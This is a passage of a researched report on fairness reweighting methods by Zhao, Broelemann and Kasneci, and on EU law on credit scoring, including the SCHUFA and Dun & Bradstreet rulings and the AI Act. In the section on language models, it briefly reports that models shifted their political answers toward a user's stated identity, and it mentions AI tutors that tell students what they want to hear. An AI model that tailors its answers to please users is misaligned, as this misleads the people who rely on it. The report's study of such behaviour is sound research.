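The headline figure probably overstates the practical danger. In two of the four datasets, the model's task was to identify gender, so the gendered words gave the answer. The differences were less common in the other two. Only 54.8% of all combinations had what the paper calls a considerable effect, and it set the threshold at a fifth of a standard deviation, which is small by the usual convention. The models were also old and small, with at most about 355 million parameters.

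### Reweighting by cause and effect

Zhao, the NoBIAS doctoral researcher at SCHUFA, wrote two papers on reweighting with Broelemann, Ruggieri and Kasneci. Standard reweighting gives the same weight to everyone in the same group with the same outcome. In *Causal Fairness-Guided Dataset Reweighting using Neural Networks* (2023), Zhao, Broelemann and colleagues instead give each record its own weight, based on how much the person's outcome would change if their sex or race were different.

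They mainly try to reduce the *total effect* of the sensitive attribute *S* on the outcome *Y*:

P(*Y* | do(*S* = 1)) − P(*Y* | do(*S* = 0))

The term "do(*S* = 1)" means setting everyone's sex to, say, male and letting all the consequences follow, including any effects on occupation or working hours. This is not the same as comparing the men and women in the data, who may also differ for reasons unrelated to sex.

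The method starts from a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from each feature to the features it influences. One neural network is structured like the graph and learns to predict each feature from its causes. A second network shares everything with it, except that the researchers set the person's sex by hand. Running the second network twice gives a predicted income for each person as a man and as a woman. Another network, called a *discriminator*, then tries to identify from the predictions which setting produced them.

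For each record *k*, *d*ₖ is the difference between the discriminator's scores for the two predictions. The algorithm chooses weights *w*ₖ that make the sum of *w*ₖ*d*ₖ as small as possible, which gives more weight to people whose predicted outcome changes little and less to those whose outcome changes a lot. No weight can be negative, the weights must average 1, and the average of (*w*ₖ − 1)² cannot exceed a limit *T*. This limit is meant to stop the algorithm from discarding too much information, but at the chosen setting of 1.5, the algorithm could still give 60% of the records a weight of zero and the rest a weight of 2.5.

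On Adult, a dataset of American census records from 1994, reweighting cut the total effect of sex on income from 0.1854 to 0.0017. On the COMPAS data about reoffending, it cut the effect of race from 0.2389 to 0.0037. Training four standard kinds of model on the reweighted records lowered their accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points on Adult, from about 81.8%, and 0.2 points on COMPAS, from about 65%. CFGAN, a rival method that generates artificial records, left effects of 0.0106 on Adult and 0.0364 on COMPAS.

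These results are less conclusive than they look. Zhao and colleagues estimated the effects from the discriminator's output, and the algorithm sets its weights to reduce those same estimates. They also report the effects only for the datasets, so the results do not show whether the four models trained on them made fairer predictions. Good accuracy on Adult is also easy to achieve, since always guessing the more common income group would be right 75% of the time.

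The method also depends on the causal graph. Zhao and colleagues took theirs from earlier publications and acknowledged that people who work with real data often have no adequate graph. If the graph lacks an arrow from sex to working hours, the method cannot remove any bias that operates through hours. Two of the authors worked at SCHUFA, but the group ran no tests on credit bureau data.

In the Adult dataset, older people from countries such as Germany and India tended to get the highest weights, and younger black people from Caribbean countries such as Jamaica and Haiti got low ones. Zhao and colleagues trained a small decision tree to tell the top tenth of weights from the bottom tenth. It put everyone under 38 in the bottom group, along with black people aged 38 to 57, and everyone else in the top group. They treat this as a clue to where sex affects income most. But a model trained with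 these weights also learns less from young black immigrants, so correcting for sex could make predictions about them worse. Zhao and colleagues do not test for this in the paper.

### The sufficiency rule

The same four researchers chose a different definition of fairness for their next paper, *Enhancing Fairness through Reweighting* (Zhao, Broelemann and colleagues, 2024). The *sufficiency rule* requires people who get the same decision to have the same average outcome in every group. The *sufficiency gap* measures how far a model falls short of this rule. For a lender, it is the average of two differences between the groups, one in the share of approved applicants who repay and one in the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted.

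In the loan example from the previous section, 80% of approved applicants in each group repay, so the first difference is zero. Among refused applicants, 28 of 40 in group A (70%) and 64 of 70 in group B (91%) would have defaulted. Including this second difference raises the sufficiency gap from zero to about 0.11.

According to an appendix, a practical reason for a lender to prefer this rule is that the lender can see whether approved applicants repay. It has no such records for the people it refused, so it can observe only half of the sufficiency gap. The appendix also says that comparing the outcomes of approved applicants reflects the decision-maker's point of view. A good payer whom the lender wrongly refused might care more about how often good payers in each group are refused.

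The algorithm gives each training record a probability of selection, draws a subset, and trains a model on it. It then checks whether what the model has learned predicts the outcome in the same way for each group, adjusts the probabilities, and repeats this 500 to 2,000 times. Most probabilities end up close to 0 or 1, so the method mostly selects records rather than weighting them. The check comes from invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a technique for teaching models to ignore misleading cues, such as the grass behind a cow in a photograph. IRM normally applies the check as a penalty during training, but a large network can keep the penalty low and still rely on the misleading cue.

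| | Untreated: accuracy / gap | Reweighting: accuracy / gap | IRM penalty: accuracy / gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 76.8% / 0.173 | 76.3% / 0.028 | 75.3% / 0.068 |
| Hair colour in photos | 95.6% / 0.210 | 95.3% / 0.045 | 94.6% / 0.088 |
| Adult | 83.1% / 0.160 | 82.7% / 0.036 | 82.5% / 0.032 |
| COMPAS | 65.2% / 0.276 | 64.7% / 0.068 | 64.5% / 0.078 |

Reweighting cut the gap by more than three quarters on all four datasets, none of which is about lending, and lowered accuracy by at most half a percentage point. It clearly outperformed the simpler IRM penalty on text and images, where the networks are larger. On Adult, the penalty did slightly better, but the difference was well within the margin of error.

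The comparison also included a method that Zhao, Kasneci and others had proposed in 2023 to equalise the rate of favourable decisions. The method raised the sufficiency gap on Adult from 0.160 to 0.230 and on COMPAS from 0.276 to 0.285, although it lowered the gap on the other two datasets. Kasneci has therefore worked on methods for fairness measures that can conflict, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that these measures are generally incompatible.

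### Political and moral leanings of language models

Much of Kasneci's recent research is about language models. The Munich Center for Machine Learning's page *Research Group Gjergji Kasneci* lists 2026 papers on controlling how such models reason about morality and on AI tutors that tell students what they want to hear.

This interest goes back at least to *GermanPartiesQA* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2024), which Kasneci co-wrote. The researchers gave six commercial models 418 statements from the Wahl-O-Mat, an official German website that compares users' opinions with political parties' positions. All six models' answers matched the positions of left-wing and green parties most closely. The answers also changed with the user's stated identity. When the prompt introduced the user as Friedrich Merz, then the conservatives' parliamentary leader, agreement with his party rose by 8.7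 percentage points. Telling the model that it was a politician had much the same effect as telling it that the user was one, so Batzner and colleagues describe the change as adaptation to context more than flattery.

Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026), with Kasneci again the last author, studied what shifts these leanings in *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*. They had 12 models endorse or reject a moral value, then answer the 62 questions of the Political Compass, a popular online test that places people between −10 and 10 on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. On average, models landed 6.5 points further left on the economic axis when they endorsed fairness than when they rejected it. Endorsing respect for authority moved them 6.8 points towards the authoritarian end, and 9.3 points when the task was to win over a voter with that value.

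People showed a similar pattern in a small comparison with 30 participants in each group. Those who mostly accepted utilitarian choices, which aim at the greatest overall benefit, were 0.8 points further right and 1.9 points more authoritarian than those who mostly rejected them. The models moved 2.4 and 2.0 points, so the economic link was stronger in the models than in people. The test has no neutral option, which may have pushed some answers to one side. Yuan and colleagues warn against treating the results as a model's beliefs.

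The connection to the survey's kind of bias is indirect, because an opinion about taxes is not a decision about a person. Yuan and colleagues worry that small changes in wording, or hints about someone's identity, could lead a model to judge equivalent cases differently. They did not test this on decisions about people, such as who gets a loan.

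## What did the survey say about the law, and what has changed since?

The legal passages of "Bias in Data-driven AI Systems" describe EU law as it stood in 2019, before the EU had a law specifically about AI. Ntoutsi and colleagues relied mainly on two older bodies of law. Anti-discrimination law forbids unequal treatment on certain grounds, such as sex or ethnic origin. Data protection law, above all the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), controls what organisations may do with information about identifiable people. Both had gaps, and judges and legislators have since closed some of them, partly in cases about credit scores.

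### Proving discrimination

Anti-discrimination law normally applies only after someone has made a decision. A person refused a loan, for example, needs *prima facie* evidence, meaning enough to suggest that the lender treated them worse because of a protected characteristic such as ethnic origin. This is hard to show if nobody knows why a formula refused them. Ntoutsi and colleagues expected it to be difficult in many cases, because private companies do not normally have to give reasons for their decisions.

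The law also covers only certain characteristics in certain settings. *Fairness in Agreement With European Values* (Bringas Colmenarejo, Nannini and colleagues, 2022), a position paper that Kasneci co-wrote, lists the EU directives, which forbid discrimination by sex both at work and in the supply of goods and services, but discrimination by age, disability, religion or sexual orientation only at work. A bank that refuses older borrowers does not break these directives, although national law may forbid it.

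*Direct* discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. *Indirect* discrimination means applying a seemingly neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without good justification. Ntoutsi and colleagues expected most AI cases to be indirect, since a system is more likely to use a person's address than their sex. Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues agree and see little cause for concern about direct discrimination, partly because deliberately building it into a model would affect the model's accuracy. This reason is weak, because when groups repay at different rates, as in the earlier loan example, knowing an applicant's group makes the predictions better, so the lender has a commercial reason to use it.

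A lender accused of indirect discrimination can argue that its rule serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. Ntoutsi and colleagues were unsure whether showing that the system's decisions make economic sense would be enough. Neither the later judgments on credit scores nor the EU's AI Act settles this. The answer probably depends largely on what counts as "necessary". In the loan example, equal approval rates reduced the number of repaid loans from 72 to 67 out of 90. A court would have to decide whether five more repaid loans justify approving twice as many people in one group as in the other. A lender could hardly call a gap necessary if a known method removed it at almost no cost, but experiments cannot determine how much cost a lender should have to accept.

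### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Ntoutsi and colleagues called its effectiveness uncertain. One difficulty was that a credit bureau only calculates the score that a bank then uses, so the bureau could say that it had made no decision.

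SCHUFA took this position in a dispute with a woman known in the court papers as OQ. A lender had refused her a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the company for its data about her and asked it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it treated the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets and said its clients made the actual decisions. In 2018, OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse. The commissioner rejected the complaint, and she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. In October 2021, while Kasneci was SCHUFA's chief technology officer, that court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) how to interpret Article 22. He left the post before the judgment.

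In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU decided that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision. This was the court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). The court found the word "decision" broad enough to include a calculated probability that someone will pay. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated. The effect on people was significant because, as the Wiesbaden court had found, banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low.

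The judges also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the bureau would not have to explain to the applicant how it had reached the score, and the bank could not explain it because it generally does not know.

As a result, the GDPR forbids this kind of scoring unless the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the person has given explicit consent, or EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards. According to the CJEU, those safeguards must include measures to prevent discriminatory effects and the right to challenge the decision and have a human intervene. This goes further than what Ntoutsi and colleagues had found in 2019, when they could point only to a recital, one of the explanatory passages at the start of an EU law. The judges used that recital to set out what a national law on scoring must contain.

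The EU Court of Justice did not decide whether SCHUFA had broken the law. It left the Wiesbaden court to assess whether a section of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act was a valid exception. The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about this, because the section regulates the use of scores but not their creation.

The ruling also applies only when the client "draws strongly" on the score. If a bank gives real weight to other information, the score could fall outside Article 22. A bank whose staff simply follow the score might claim to do the same, so the protection depends on somebody checking how banks actually decide.

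### What a refused applicant can find out

In the next major case, an Austrian phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as a poor risk. The agency told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". According to the administrative court in Vienna, the information she received even suggested that she was creditworthy. A court-appointed expert thought she should get the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores the agency had calculated in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation.

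In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that people in her position have a right to an explanation of how the company actually used their data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is short and clear enough to understand. Telling them how far a change in their data would have led to a different result may be enough.

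If a company objects that the explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. According to the CJEU's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), national law cannot have a blanket rule denying access whenever a trade secret is at stake. A bureau can therefore no longer withhold its factors just by calling them secret, as SCHUFA did with OQ.

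Kasneci's two methods for explaining decisions would each meet this standard only in part. LICON's slopes come close to what the judges suggested, but they are a poor guide to the effect of large changes, which someone who missed the cut-off by a wide margin needs to know. A customer given all the rules and weights of a model tree might reasonably complain that this was the kind of step-by-step description the judges had rejected.

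The right to an explanation fills much of the gap that Ntoutsi and colleagues saw in the duty to give reasons, at least for automated decisions, but it is less useful for proving discrimination. An applicant might learn that she would have got the loan at another address, which would be a good reason to suspect a proxy. But she would not learn whether the lender refuses members of her ethnic group more often than other applicants, and a case about indirect discrimination depends on that comparison. The list of scores that the Vienna expert wanted might help, but it contains other people's data, so an authority or court would have to decide whether she could see it.

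### Which records a lender may use

The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, but Ntoutsi and colleagues point out that this does not prevent anyone from selecting data badly. For example, a dataset's records of missed payments may all be correct while the same people's punctual payments are missing. They found few rules on selection and cited the EU regulation on official statistics as an example of one.

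German law already restricted the use of address data in scoring, one of the survey's main examples of a proxy. Under the 2017 section of the Federal Data Protection Act at issue in the SCHUFA case, a company may not use a score calculated from address data alone, and it must tell the person beforehand if address data play any part. This is weak protection against bias, because an address can still count alongside other features. The section also requires the data to be demonstrably relevant to the prediction, but a proxy that predicts well easily meets this requirement.

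On the day of the scoring judgment, the CJEU also limited how long credit bureaus may keep records of people whose remaining debts were cancelled after insolvency. Germany's public register shows the cancellation for six months, but credit bureaus kept the information for three years under their own code of conduct, and it counted against the people concerned. The CJEU's *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023) explains that the cancellation is meant to let people take part in economic life again, so bureaus may not keep the record longer than the public register does. Data protection law can therefore control which records go into a score, which the survey does not mention. The judges acted to protect the individuals in the records and did not require the remaining records to be representative of the population.

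The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, comes much closer to the general rule on data quality that Ntoutsi and colleagues had found lacking. It places the heaviest duties on *high-risk* systems, which include those used to assess people's creditworthiness. Providers of these systems must check their data for biases that are likely to harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent and correct them. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines a *provider* as an organisation that develops a system and either sells it or puts it into service under its own name, and a *deployer* as one that uses a system. A credit bureau that builds its own AI scoring system would normally be a provider.

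These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council of the EU postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The stated reason is that delays in technical standards and national supervision made compliance harder than expected. The duties will apply to listed uses such as credit scoring from December 2027, almost eight years after the survey appeared, and to AI in products that already have their own safety laws from August 2028.

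### Using ethnic origin to remove bias

Most methods for reducing bias require data on which group each person belongs to. Article 9 of the GDPR forbids organisations from processing *special categories* of data, such as ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not special categories, although either can be a basis for discrimination. A lender can therefore compare its decisions about men and women under the ordinary data protection rules, but it needs an exception to compare its decisions about different ethnic groups.

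Ntoutsi and colleagues discuss two exceptions. One is explicit consent, which can skew the data because the people who agree may differ from those who refuse. The other, Article 9(2)(g), allows processing for reasons of "substantial public interest". They thought removing bias "arguably" qualified. But this exception also requires a basis in EU or national law, and in 2019 the EU had no law on removing bias from AI that a lender could rely on.

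The AI Act provided one in its original Article 10(5), which let providers of high-risk systems use special categories of data, in exceptional cases, to detect and correct bias. The Digital Omnibus moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. In the recitals, the European Parliament and Council of the EU state that detecting and correcting bias "constitute a substantial public interest" and cite Article 9(2)(g). The EU has thus adopted the interpretation that the survey raised as a possibility. The permission is also meant to apply before the high-risk duties do, so that providers can prepare.

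The conditions are strict, and the law firm Cuatrecasas lists several in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Artificial or anonymised data must be inadequate for the purpose, and the organisation must limit any reuse, keep the data secure and delete them once it has corrected the bias. The EU's data protection bodies had asked in January 2026 for the permission to remain narrow and strictly necessary, National Law Review reported.

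Some methods fit the duty to delete better than others. Reweighting needs ethnic origin only during training, although later checks would need it again. Separate cut-offs for each ethnic group require every new applicant's ethnic origin. They also conflict with another part of Article 22, which forbids automated decisions that rely on special categories of data, except with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. And if the lender refuses someone in group A whose score would have been high enough in group B, that person has an obvious complaint of direct discrimination. Group cut-offs, which did best in Cruz and Hardt's comparison, may therefore be the hardest method to use lawfully for ethnic origin.

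Even under Article 4a, a lender that has never recorded its customers' ethnic origin would have to ask them or estimate it, and errors in the estimates would carry over into any measurement of bias.

The GDPR itself may also change. The European Commission proposed amending it in a separate bill, which would add another ground for processing sensitive data in AI systems, according to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They want to keep the existing definition of personal data, and negotiations on the final text come next, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

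### The position paper on the draft AI Act

Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues published their paper in July 2022, while the AI Act was still a draft. The paper addresses legislation more directly than any part of the survey does. Kasneci and Xuan Zhao, two of the co-authors, both listed SCHUFA and the University of Tübingen as their affiliations, and NoBIAS was one of the paper's two funders.

Their main technical criticism is that the draft concentrated on bias in datasets. Bias can also come from the developer's choice of algorithm, of what to optimise, and of how to measure success. Two lenders could train models on the same representative records and still treat a minority differently from each other, because one minimised total errors and the other limited the difference in error rates between groups. The draft also gave little guidance on what to do when reducing bias makes someone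 worse off.

Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues also argue that the draft may place "unreasonable trust in human operators" to recognise bias. Dhaini and colleagues later found differences between the sexes in explanations, which supports this concern.

The paper lists seven areas in which the draft treated AI systems as high-risk, including education, employment and law enforcement. It leaves out access to essential private and public services, which matters for a credit bureau because both the draft and the final Act place credit scoring in that area. Elsewhere, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues do name credit scoring among the uses of AI with serious consequences, and they cite American evidence that lenders rejected Hispanic and black borrowers more often.

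On costs, they report a forecast that the Act would drive away investors and skilled workers, and replies from academics and policy analysts who thought the forecast exaggerated the burden. They warn that rigid and expensive rules could hinder deeper changes in how companies deal with fairness, but think it reasonable to expect the costs to fall as companies gain experience. They also criticise the draft for keeping companies' declarations of compliance from the public.

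They then describe three tensions in the debate:

- **Standardisation and localisation:** whether the same technical rules should apply everywhere or vary with the setting. A strict rule of equal numbers of boys and girls in school admissions, for instance, would make little sense in a place where war had left far fewer of one sex.
- **Utilitarian and egalitarian aims:** whether a system should produce the greatest total benefit or treat people more equally. Ordinary training, which minimises the total number of errors, can serve the majority well and a minority badly.
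- **Consequentialist and deontological ethics:** whether to judge an action by its results or by whether it is right in itself. Most fairness measures look at results, while the EU treats non-discrimination as a right.

Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues combine these into a single opposition, with local, egalitarian and rights-based approaches on one side and standardised, utilitarian and results-based approaches on the other. The draft's outright bans on certain uses of AI don't fit this division. By the paper's own account, the bans rest on fundamental rights, but they are also fully standardised, since they apply in the same form in every member state.

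They recommend technical standards where these directly support fairness, with room for local variation. They also want documentation that helps people understand how a system affects their own lives, and a procedure that gives everyone affected enough power to influence the rules. The procedure is the most ambitious of these recommendations, and they acknowledge that designing it would take extensive further work. The paper can help a lender describe the disagreement over whether to equalize approval rates or error rates, but it doesn't explain how to resolve it.
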